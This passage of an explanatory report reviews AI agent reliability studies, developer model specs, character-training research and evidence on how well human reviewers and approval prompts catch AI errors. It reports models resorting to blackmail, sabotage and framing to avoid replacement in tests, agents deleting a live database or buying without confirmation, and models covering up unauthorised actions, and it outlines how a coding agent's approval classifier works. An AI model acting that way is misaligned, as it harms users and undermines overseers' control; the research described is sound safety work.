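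In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied how people predict what a language model will do. They showed people how a model or a person had answered one question and asked whether this changed their view of how that model or person would do on another. They used about 19,000 of these judgments to model how people generalise from what they have seen. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable language models could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people would choose to give them, because their impressive answers led people to trust them with questions they could not handle.

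The language models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier. Current models make far fewer mistakes, but that doesn't show whether the remaining mistakes are easier to predict.

### Has reliability kept up with capability?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University made the most thorough recent measurements in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They tested AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as web browsers and databases. Their twelve measures, in four groups, are based on ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people.

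| Group | What the researchers did | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times | Whether the agent succeeded every time, took similar steps in a similar order, and used similar amounts of time and money |
| Robustness | Reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed data formats | How much of its original success rate the agent kept |
| Predictability | Asked the agent after each task how confident it was | Whether its confidence matched its success rate and separated successes from failures |
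| Safety | Had another AI model read the record of each task | How often the agent broke a rule, and how serious the worst breach was |

"Predictability" is used more narrowly here than usual, to mean whether the agent can recognise its own failures. Vafa and colleagues instead studied whether people can foresee failures.

The consistency measure shows why a success rate alone is not enough. For each task, the researchers take the share of runs in which the agent succeeded, p, and calculate (2p − 1)². The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. They then average the results over all tasks. Two agents that each succeed 60% of the time can therefore have very different scores. If the first always solves the same 60% of tasks, it scores 1. If the second has a 60% chance on every task, its score is 0.04. Given five attempts at each task, the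 second agent would solve about 99% of tasks at least once but only about 8% every time. A company could give the first agent the tasks it can do and keep the rest for its staff, but it couldn't divide the work this way with the second. Five runs give only a rough measurement, though, because chance would raise the second agent's expected score from 0.04 to about 0.23.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Working as agents, the models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general research and file handling, and 26 from τ-bench, a simulated airline service desk where agents change bookings and issue refunds.

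Success rates rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA's more open-ended tasks. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. They tended to choose the same kinds of steps but change their order between runs, which makes their work harder to audit. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

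The agents coped well when a tool failed or a database returned its fields in a new format, but many handled changes in wording less well. An agent might book the right flight when asked for one on "Friday morning" and the wrong one when asked for "Friday AM". This is a problem for a hospital, because doctors phrase the same request in different ways and have no reason to expect the phrasing to matter.

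Results on confidence were mixed. Newer models, especially Anthropic's, were better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. But an agent that succeeds on 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, and a reviewer still can't tell from its confidence which tasks to check. The models' ability to separate successes from failures had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors. Kelly's plan for PrISM to pass uncertain cases to clinicians depends on this ability.

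Safety improved more clearly. The newest models broke fewer rules, and most breaches were minor or moderate, most commonly charging or refunding the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average would hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% would still score highly.

The overall score may still overstate the progress in reliability. For predictability it uses the Brier score, which is 1 minus the average squared gap between an agent's confidence and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. An agent that always reports its average success rate scores 0.75 if it succeeds half the time and 0.91 if it succeeds 90% of the time. In both cases its confidence is the same for every task, so it can't help anyone find the failures. A rise in accuracy alone can therefore raise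 the reliability score. The researchers also turned off the models' deliberate randomness where they could, and acknowledge that agents may be less consistent in normal use.

Other limits make it hard to say whether the results understate or overstate reliability elsewhere. The researchers used two sets of tasks, with one software setup for each, and an AI model judged safety. Test errors can also distort the measurements. In τ-bench, 24 of the original 50 airline tasks contained errors, and removing them made the agents look much better calibrated. Some of the agents' apparent overconfidence had come from right answers that the test marked wrong.

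Rabanser and colleagues argue that measurements like theirs could have warned of several public failures. In two of these, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator agent bought something without the user's confirmation. Tests of rule-breaking would plausibly have exposed both weaknesses, but the researchers matched their measures to the incidents afterwards and did not test the systems before they failed.

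Later work has begun to turn the measures into conditions for use. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes that testers set minimum results before the runs begin and report each measure separately. Otherwise, a bank that has already seen the scores can choose a minimum that its favourite system passes, and a good result for consistency can make up for a poor one on prohibited transactions. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability for systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory. Recoverability matters because a hospital can tolerate more unpredictable behaviour from a system whose actions it can undo.

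None of these scores measures whether predictable systems earn trust. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which the most common concern was unreliability, including the work of checking for errors. That suggests people would welcome more reliable systems. But the worries people list may differ from what makes them depend on a system. Vafa and colleagues' results suggest that people can become more willing to depend on a model without getting better at predicting it.

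### Fixed rules or trained judgment

Tests cover only the situations that someone thought to include. For other situations, an institution might look at how the developer intends its model to behave. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish long documents about this, which reflect a choice between giving a model rules and training it to use judgment.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes several advantages of rules. People can know them in advance and identify violations more easily. Rules do not depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, and they make a model harder to manipulate. Suppose DocBot had a rule never to propose more than the maximum dose on a drug's label. A pharmacist could use a simple program to check whether DocBot followed the rule in thousands of cases, and a doctor who saw a higher dose would know at once that something had gone wrong.

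The rule can fail in cases its author did not foresee. A dying patient who has built up a tolerance to a painkiller, for example, may need more than the label allows. A system with good judgment could recognise this, but judgment also makes behaviour harder to predict and to check. The pharmacist could no longer treat every high dose as a fault. Someone would have to decide whether each exception was justified, and two competent doctors might disagree.

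Anthropic mostly prefers judgment to fixed rules. A company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to "generalize and apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules" to cope with new situations. Claude's constitution still contains some absolute prohibitions. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany points out that it also ranks priorities, defines terms and gives many examples, which help people interpret the model's decisions even where the constitution offers only broad principles.

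OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) relies more visibly on a procedure for settling conflicts. It sets out a chain of command for the model to follow, in which OpenAI's instructions come first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then those of the user. OpenAI says most of the document consists of guidelines that developers and users can override within limits set by the company. A hospital can therefore work out whose instruction should prevail when a patient asks DocBot for something the hospital has forbidden. But it can't assume that a model will behave as it did in another hospital, because the other hospital may have changed the defaults.

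The companies differ in emphasis, since both documents combine firm limits with room for interpretation. That combination makes sense for institutions too. A rule is most useful where a mistake would be severe and exceptions are rare, as when a patient has a recorded allergy to a drug. A fixed script for explaining a diagnosis to a frightened patient would be easy to check but often unkind.

Publication also lets people distinguish intended behaviour from unintended behaviour, according to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*. A hospital that sees DocBot refuse a request can look up whether the developer wanted that. But the document describes an aim, and OpenAI acknowledged in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec that the models it had released did not yet fully reflect the text. Anthropic's constitution covers only its mainline models, so a customer with a specialised model can't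 assume that it applies. An institution may also understand the developer's intentions and reject them, as the Pentagon did when it objected to Claude's constitution.

### Does trained character carry over to new situations?

A published set of principles helps people predict a model's behavior only if training makes the model act on those principles in situations the training did not include. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where training at first failed to do this. Anthropic had trained its Claude 4 models to behave well mainly through conversations. Researchers then placed the models in fictional dilemmas as agents with access to tools. In one, a model that was about to be replaced discovered that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The models sometimes resorted to blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues now think the main cause was that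 the safety training had included almost no cases of a model using tools. A customer who had watched an earlier Claude model behave well in thousands of chats would have had poor grounds for predicting what it would do with access to a company's email.

The researchers tried several ways to close the gap, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often the model misbehaved in three dilemmas involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

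Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI system resisting temptation in similar dilemmas reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI system reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

The researchers next tried examples less like the test, in which a human user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice. These worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas similar to the test, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The model also did better in a broader automated assessment of its behaviour. The quality of the advice was essential. When the researchers left out a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

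In a separate experiment, a model's rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19% after it was trained on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving admirably, although the stories were not about blackmail. In tests on a smaller model, improvements from the constitution documents also survived a later stage of training by trial and error, which could have undone them.

These results suggest that a model can learn something more general than a list of correct responses, but they also give AI buyers reason to be wary of test scores. Training on dilemmas that resembled the test improved the test score but did not improve results on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained partly in this way, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. If a supplier truthfully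 told BetterTogether that its model had passed a well-known safety test, the hospital would learn little unless it also knew whether the supplier had trained the model on similar cases. It would learn more by testing the model on its own cases, which the supplier had never seen.

Other experiments show how hard it is to infer a model's behaviour from its training examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how they were supposed to behave, then trained both on the same examples of good behaviour. The models generalised from those examples to different values. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) of Google DeepMind investigated why removing bad examples from training data often fails to remove the bad behaviour. A tendency to blackmail in a contrived test passed from the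 model that wrote the training answers to the model trained on them. For some small sets of questions, having a different model write the answers removed the tendency, but deleting the questions did not. Engels and Nanda do not know exactly which features of the data carried it. A hospital that reads a summary of the training has little chance of working this out if a developer with all the data cannot.

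The evidence is more encouraging for faults that researchers have already identified and can measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods against ten such faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence that developers can fix a known fault without merely teaching a model to pass one test, but it does not show how a model will behave in ways no one has thought to measure.

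Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, is less optimistic overall. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), he writes that alignment training frequently fails to generalise, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow settings. He reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorised actions. He studies models' internals partly to predict how training will affect their behaviour, which developers cannot yet do well enough.

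Lindsey's account is compatible with the blackmail experiments. Kutasov and colleagues found methods that transferred to particular tests, but they warn that their tests cannot rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere. They worked mainly with two older models and do not know how well the methods will suit more capable ones. Lindsey wrote seven months later, after incidents outside the laboratory, and covered a wider range of training. Neither account is independent, since both come from the company that trains Claude, though Lindsey's is harder to explain as advertising. Good character training gives an institution reason to expect fewer serious failures overall, but it is a weak basis for predicting what a model will do in a particular ward or office where nobody has tested it.

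### The limits of predictability

An AI system can be predictable and still behave badly, like the boss in Mayer and colleagues' example who always punishes the bearer of bad news. In the Princeton measure, an agent that fails every task every time gets a perfect score for consistency. Rabanser and colleagues make the same point about their scores as a whole, since an agent could be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing the wrong goal.

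Steady good behaviour creates a different danger, because reviewers have less reason to stay alert. Suppose DocBot makes errors in 50 of every 1,000 plans and a doctor catches 60% of the bad plans, so 20 get through. The developer then improves DocBot until only one plan in 1,000 is wrong. A doctor who reviews 20 plans each working day now gets a plan with an error about once in ten weeks. Even if she becomes less attentive and catches only 10% of the bad plans, fewer than one per 1,000 gets through, and patients are much safer than before.

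Her inattention becomes harmful if an update or a change in the hospital's patients brings the old error rate back. If she still catches only 10%, 45 bad plans in every 1,000 will get through, more than twice as many as when DocBot had the same error rate and she was watching for mistakes. That will continue until someone notices that the system has become worse, and reviewers often don't notice.

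## How often do human reviewers catch an AI system's mistakes?

Whether a doctor's review makes patients safer depends on how often DocBot is wrong (e), what share of its errors she catches (the detection rate, c) and what share of its correct plans she wrongly changes (the false override rate, f). If she puts right every error she catches, then after her review

final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

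The final error rate is the sum of the errors the reviewer misses and the errors she adds. Suppose DocBot gets 5% of plans wrong and she catches 60% of those errors. The ones she misses amount to 2% of all plans. If she wrongly changes 2% of the good plans, she adds another 1.9%, for a final error rate of 3.9%, which is better than DocBot alone. If she wrongly changes 4% of them, the final rate is 5.8%, and patients would be better off without her review.

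### How good does a reviewer have to be?

Review reduces errors only while the false override rate stays below a break-even point:

f < ce ÷ (1 − e)

| AI error rate | Break-even false override rate if the reviewer catches 60% of errors | If she catches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.7% | 10% |
| 5% | 3.2% | 4.7% |
| 1% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.06% | 0.09% |

If an AI system has a 5% error rate and a doctor catches 60% of the errors, her review helps on balance only if she spoils fewer than about one good plan in 32. If the error rate falls to 1%, she has to spoil fewer than one in 165. With a more accurate system, it therefore takes fewer wrong changes to outweigh her corrections, even if she catches many more of the errors. At a 1% error rate, a doctor who catches 90% of the errors still does harm on balance if she wrongly changes one good plan in 100.

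A hospital can apply the same test without knowing DocBot's error rate by asking specialists to judge the plans that the doctor changed. If her good changes outnumber her bad ones, her review is reducing errors.

The formula assumes that every error caught is fixed, but a doctor may replace a wrong plan with another wrong one. If she detects 60% of errors and repairs only two-thirds of those, she corrects just 40% of them, and her break-even point with a 5% error rate drops from 3.2% to 2.1%. The formula also counts all errors equally. A hospital might reasonably keep a reviewer who adds more errors than she removes if her errors lead to unnecessary blood tests and the DocBot errors she removes would have killed people.

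### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Researchers can measure which errors doctors miss by planting some, since the missed errors can't be found by looking at the plans doctors change. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult or ignore recommendations from the language model ChatGPT-4o. The researchers offered half of the doctors error-free recommendations and, for the other half, put deliberate errors into three of the six.

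Doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 73.3% for doctors with partly wrong advice. The score covered their reasoning and proposed next steps as well as the diagnosis. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 20). Their first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time in the first group and 76.1% in the second. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

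These averages understate the effect of a flawed recommendation, because half of the second group's cases came with sound recommendations. If the second group did as well as the first on those cases, its doctors chose the right diagnosis in only about 62% of the cases with flawed recommendations, which is close to the detection rate in the example above. Some doctors who got a flawed case right had never looked at the recommendation, so those who read it probably did worse than 62%.

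The researchers attribute the gap to automation bias. Their design can't fully establish this, because no group worked without ChatGPT and doctors who received wrong advice also went without correct advice. The planted errors misled doctors if they would have got 85% of those cases right unaided, but only deprived them of help if they would have got 62% right. Either way, training, freedom to ignore the system and an average of 12 minutes per case were not enough to make up for bad recommendations.

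*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports the same group's test of a remedy. In it, 72 doctors with AI training worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations again contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The researchers calculated each rating by averaging the judgments of three AI models from different families.

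The doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be slight or large enough to undo most of the damage seen in the first trial.

The traffic light cues, which Qazi and colleagues call a nudge, remind doctors to be careful and also give them three other models' assessments of the case. How well this would work in a hospital depends on whether those models make the same mistakes as ChatGPT. They can probably spot an error that a researcher inserted by hand more easily than one ChatGPT made itself, since models trained on similar text may make similar errors. A green light on a shared mistake could leave the doctor more confident in it than she would have been with no light.

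Doctors may also fail to correct an AI system after seeing evidence against it. Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes two experiments by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues, in which an AI system labelled patients with a fictitious disease as highly sensitive to a treatment or not. In the first experiment, the labels were wrong because the treatment worked moderately well in both groups. Doctors who saw the results still judged it highly effective for the patients labelled highly sensitive and only moderately effective for the others. In the second, as many patients recovered without the treatment as with it, and the doctors made the same kind of mistake. They did no better than laypeople in an earlier study.

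Here the label changed how the doctors read the outcomes, so seeing more outcomes gave them little protection. Viñas and colleagues think the effect may be weaker in specialties where doctors constantly adjust treatment to the patient's response.

### Professionals who ignore good advice

Reviewers can also fail in the opposite direction. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, on whether human oversight prevents discrimination. In it, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to.

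The applicants were real people who had earlier done a timed arithmetic task and decided how much of a loan to pay back, so the researchers knew how good each choice was. The professionals earned more if they chose well. About a third of them worked alone. Another third received advice from a "generic" AI system that used gender and nationality in its predictions, and the rest from a "fair" one that did not. The researchers told those who received advice which system they had and what its preferences were.

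Even when a system favoured one applicant by the widest possible margin, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with about 50% for someone who ignored the advice. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the generic one, and they didn't rate it as any fairer.

The bankers earned less than they would have by following the AI's recommendations. Borrowers they chose without AI repaid about 109 tokens on a loan of 100, no better than borrowers picked at random. With the generic system's advice, the bankers' choices repaid 110, while the borrowers it recommended would have repaid 120. With the fair system's advice, their choices repaid 107, while its recommended borrowers would have repaid 115. The pattern in hiring was similar but weaker.

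In the formula's terms, these reviewers had a high false override rate with no benefit to offset it. If a system is right more than half the time, a reviewer who overrides it at the same rate whether it is right or wrong will make it worse.

The professionals did not remove the generic system's bias towards German applicants either, and it carried over into their choices. With the fair system, German professionals still favoured German applicants. The effect on gender is less clear. The report's summary describes the generic system as introducing a bias against women, but the detailed results show that professionals working alone favoured women and that both systems reduced this preference. The generic system's advice turned it into a preference for men only among male professionals.

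*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, concludes that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment, rather than automation bias. They followed the generic system more when its preferences matched their own and overrode the fair system when it conflicted with those preferences. Article 14's warning about automation bias therefore seems incomplete, since a reviewer who heeds it may simply override the system more often.

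The setting was unusually hard for a reviewer. The professionals saw only the facts the systems had already used, such as age, income and an interview score, so they could add only their own opinions about how much each should count. They never learned how their choices turned out. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, participants asked for feedback and for guidance on when to override. They also tended to put their employer's interests ahead of their own sense of fairness, so a bank that wants its loan officers to catch discrimination would have to tell them to. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that organisations audit the overrides as well as the AI.

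### The average across experiments

The trials with doctors and the one with bankers point to opposite faults. The standard estimate of how people and AI perform together on average comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. People with AI performed better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 standard deviations. According to the summary in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), people and AI did better together when the people had started out ahead of the AI, but human involvement often made the results worse when the AI was ahead.

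The break-even formula predicts this. If the AI is more accurate than the reviewer, most of her disagreements with it will be mistakes, unless she can tell which cases it gets wrong.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update of the meta-analysis, found much the same pattern with newer systems included. Across 1,955 comparisons, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. That looks worse than in 2024, but the confidence interval (0.18 to 0.52) includes the earlier figure. The update adds good evidence that generative AI has not solved the problem. However, fewer than one in ten comparisons tested the AI alone, and a hospital would need that result to tell whether its reviewers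 improve on the machine.

Comparing the human-AI combination with the better partner alone is somewhat unfair to the combination, because researchers pick the better partner after seeing the scores. In a small experiment, one partner may score higher partly by luck, and an institution choosing in advance might pick the wrong one.

The results also differ between experiments far more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor predictor for any one workplace. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o did outperform GPT-4o alone. GPT-4o raised people's scores by 24 percentage points on average and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B by 16, a far smaller difference than the gap between the two models working alone.

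Feedback may account for some of the variation. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the experiments from the 2024 meta-analysis and found that human–AI combinations looked more promising when people both received explanations and learned whether their decisions had been right. The experimenters had not set out to test this, so other differences between their studies could explain the result. The finding fits the complaint of the bankers, who were given explanations but not told the results.

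### Reviewers who do catch errors

Some of the best evidence for human review comes from a software fault. Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time the tool miscalculated some scores, and nobody on the screening staff knew. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the workers' decisions with the scores the tool should have shown. The workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation if the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

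The workers could spot a faulty score without understanding the fault. They had heard what the caller said and could look up the family's history, so a score that was far too low for an alarming call stood out. The bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had no such second source of information. The county study doesn't show that the workers caught every faulty score. It also can't show how each family would have fared under a different decision, because the county made its decisions without the correct scores. But the cases were real and no researcher had designed the error, so the result is more persuasive than a laboratory finding of the same size.

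Radiologists are in a similar position because they can read the whole scan themselves. Shlomit Goldberg-Stein and colleagues at Northwell Health, a New York hospital group, examined 32,501 chest scans from patients with a suspected pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs). An AI tool checked each scan and a radiologist interpreted it. The two disagreed on about 2% of scans, and chest imaging specialists then decided which was right. The radiologist was right in 88.7% of the disagreements, as Iversen (2026) reports in *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists*.

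In roughly 700 disagreements, the radiologists correctly overruled the tool about 630 times and wrongly about 80 times, a ratio of almost eight to one. The wrong decisions affected about 0.25% of the scans the tool had got right. Most of the disagreements were over clots that the radiologist found and the tool missed. The tool missed 15% of all confirmed clots.

An earlier account of the same scans, AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*, is less favorable to the radiologists. It reports 708 disagreements, with the radiologist right in 545 (77%) and the AI right in 163 (23%). Even on those figures, review removed 382 more errors than it added.

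Neither version gives a detection rate. The specialists examined only the disagreements, so a clot that both the radiologist and the tool missed would not appear in the results. For the same reason, the radiologists' reported sensitivity (the share of clots they found) of 99.2% may be too high. If some radiologists looked less carefully after the tool reported no clot, any clots they missed as a result would count as agreement.

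Whether the human or the AI is more accurate also depends on the tool. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* compared a clot-detecting system with radiologists' reports on 3,316 patients, 717 of whom had a clot. The AI missed 23 clots and raised 2 false alarms, while the radiologists missed 60 and raised 9. If those radiologists had seen the AI's results and kept their own reading whenever the two differed, there would have been 69 errors, compared with 25 from the AI alone.

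People and machines help each other most when they make different mistakes and someone can tell which of them is wrong. In *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection*, a study at three centres, the AI alone made 43 errors, 36 of them false alarms. Radiologists alone made 29, of which 17 were missed clots. Radiologists working with the AI made 7. A false alarm is relatively easy to correct because the radiologist can check the spot the AI marked and see that it is, for example, a lymph node. When the AI misses a clot, it marks nothing, so the radiologist finds the clot only if she reads the scan as if the AI weren't there.

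Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists at one health system in daily practice, through 117,063 scans for clots. In the first year after the AI was introduced, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged, and by the second year they rejected 12%. It is hard to tell whether they had learned that the flags were usually right or had stopped checking. Death rates among patients stayed about the same, which is reassuring, but they are a rough measure because only a small share of deaths would depend on one reading.

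Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive flags, while others rejected almost none. The researchers also recorded how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the AI's alerts, as a rough sign of attention. Those who did so least and those who did so most both agreed with 81% of the flagged clots, while those in the middle agreed with 91%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the first group was bypassing the AI and the second was scrutinising it. If so, override rates alone would not distinguish the two groups.

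### Reading mammograms with AI

The largest trials have been in breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The ScreenTrustCAD trial tested AI software as a replacement for one of them on nearly 55,000 women, and one radiologist with the software found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did. But according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the radiologists tended to agree with the software too often when it had flagged a healthy woman and not often enough when it had flagged a real cancer. Without these errors, the pairing might have done even better.

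The MASAI trial, also in Sweden, used AI differently, to score every mammogram for risk. Most mammograms then went to one radiologist, while those with the highest scores went to two, who could also see the software's marks. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. A 2023 interim analysis of more than 80,000 women found that both arrangements detected cancer at a similar rate, according to Medical Brief.

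The fuller results, published in *The Lancet* in early 2026, covered about 106,000 women. They included cancers found in the two years after a clear screening, which are the best evidence of what the readers missed. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, so the trial shows only that AI-supported reading was no worse at preventing such cancers. Screening caught about 81% of the cancers in the AI group and 74% in the other. The false alarm rates were nearly the same, and radiologists had far less reading to do in the AI group.

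These results strongly support using AI with expert review. They are weaker evidence of how well the radiologists corrected the software, because the trial compared two complete screening arrangements and didn't count the AI errors that each radiologist caught. Much of the benefit may have come from deciding which mammograms a second radiologist should read. That may be the more useful lesson for a hospital, because it can improve outcomes by changing which cases reach reviewers, without having to make them more vigilant.

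### What separates success from failure

The clearest difference between these cases is whether the reviewer had information that did not come from the AI. The child welfare workers had the phone call and the radiologists had the scan. The bankers had only the AI's inputs, and they did no better with its advice than without it. The traffic light in the second trial with doctors can be seen as an attempt to supply the missing information artificially. A doctor at BetterTogether has a better chance of noticing that DocBot's plan is wrong if she examines the patient before reading it. If she reads the plan first, it may shape what she sees afterwards, as with the doctors in Viñas's experiments.

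Independent information helps little if the reviewer can't interpret it. Radiologists could overrule the clot detector because they were good at finding clots themselves. Where they were worse at it than the AI, sticking to their own reading would have done harm. But expertise in the subject isn't enough, as the trained doctors in Pakistan showed. The reviewer also has to know where the particular system tends to fail. In Smithsonian Magazine's *How AI Will Reshape Radiology*, the radiologist Paul Yi says that looking for the rare mistake among mostly correct AI readings "requires a whole mental rewiring".

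Whether reviewers correct a system depends on more than their formal authority to override it. The child welfare workers overrode faulty scores even though they sometimes had to persuade a supervisor. The bankers could override whenever they liked, but those interviewed saw their role as representing their employer and were reluctant to challenge its guidelines. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites a philosophical account by Sterz and colleagues, in which an overseer is effective only if she has the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when she should, control over her own actions (she isn't exhausted, for instance) and the intention to do the job properly.

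Faas and colleagues also studied review under time pressure. They asked psychologists and computer scientists to each check an AI system's grading of 82 student test answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Others found it more satisfying to focus on borderline grades or on the kinds of answer the AI was likely to misjudge.

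No experiment cited here varied information, expertise, authority and time separately, so their relative importance is a judgment based on comparing quite different studies. The AI Act requires "support" for reviewers, which might include time, but its list of requirements doesn't mention independent information, which seems to matter most. Independent information also takes time to gather. A doctor who forms her own view of every patient has done much of the work that DocBot was supposed to save. An institution that bought AI to save time will be tempted to ask its reviewers for quick approvals instead, and a programmer supervising an AI agent may have to give dozens of them in an hour.

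## What happens when people must approve many AI actions quickly?

AI agents that can change files, run programs or send messages usually ask permission for some of these actions, and a single task can produce hundreds of requests. The programmer supervising the agent has to judge them, often while busy with something else. Reviewers tend to pay less attention as requests accumulate, which security researchers call approval fatigue.

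Most of the evidence is about programming, where people use agents most. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions it recorded on the company's developer platform. Staff at a hospital that let DocBot order tests and send prescriptions would face a similar stream of approval requests, and approving a bad one would have worse consequences.

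### The approval loop

Agents differ in the details, but most follow the same loop. This is how it works in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article from March 2026:

1. The agent proposes an action, such as a command to delete a folder. The software around the model holds the command until something clears it.
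2. A rule or a classifier sorts the action. Fixed rules let safe actions through at once, such as reading a file. In a setting called auto mode, a classifier (here a second AI model) judges the remaining actions by comparing them with what the user asked for.
3. A person approves or refuses. In manual mode, she sees a prompt for every action that the rules have not settled. In auto mode, the software falls back on her approval only if the classifier has blocked three actions in a row, or twenty in one session.
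4. The action runs, the agent reads the result, and the loop starts again with the next action.

The person faces time pressure at the third step because the agent waits for their decision, so reading carefully slows down the work that the agent was supposed to speed up. The fourth step makes the task repetitive, since each action leads to another and most of them are harmless.

Both the classifier and the person judge actions less well when they lack context. A prompt shows a command, which may reveal little about what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that asks to build a program, a routine step. The prompt would not warn the user that one of the program's components is malicious and reads her private login key during the build.

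Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of AI agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or had flaws that could let this happen. The approval step contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on blanket approval, and in 31, the prompt showed the command but not what it would do (a few reports involved both). These figures show how approval fails but not how often, because people rarely publish a report about a prompt that worked.

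### How many dangerous commands do people catch?

The largest direct test appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

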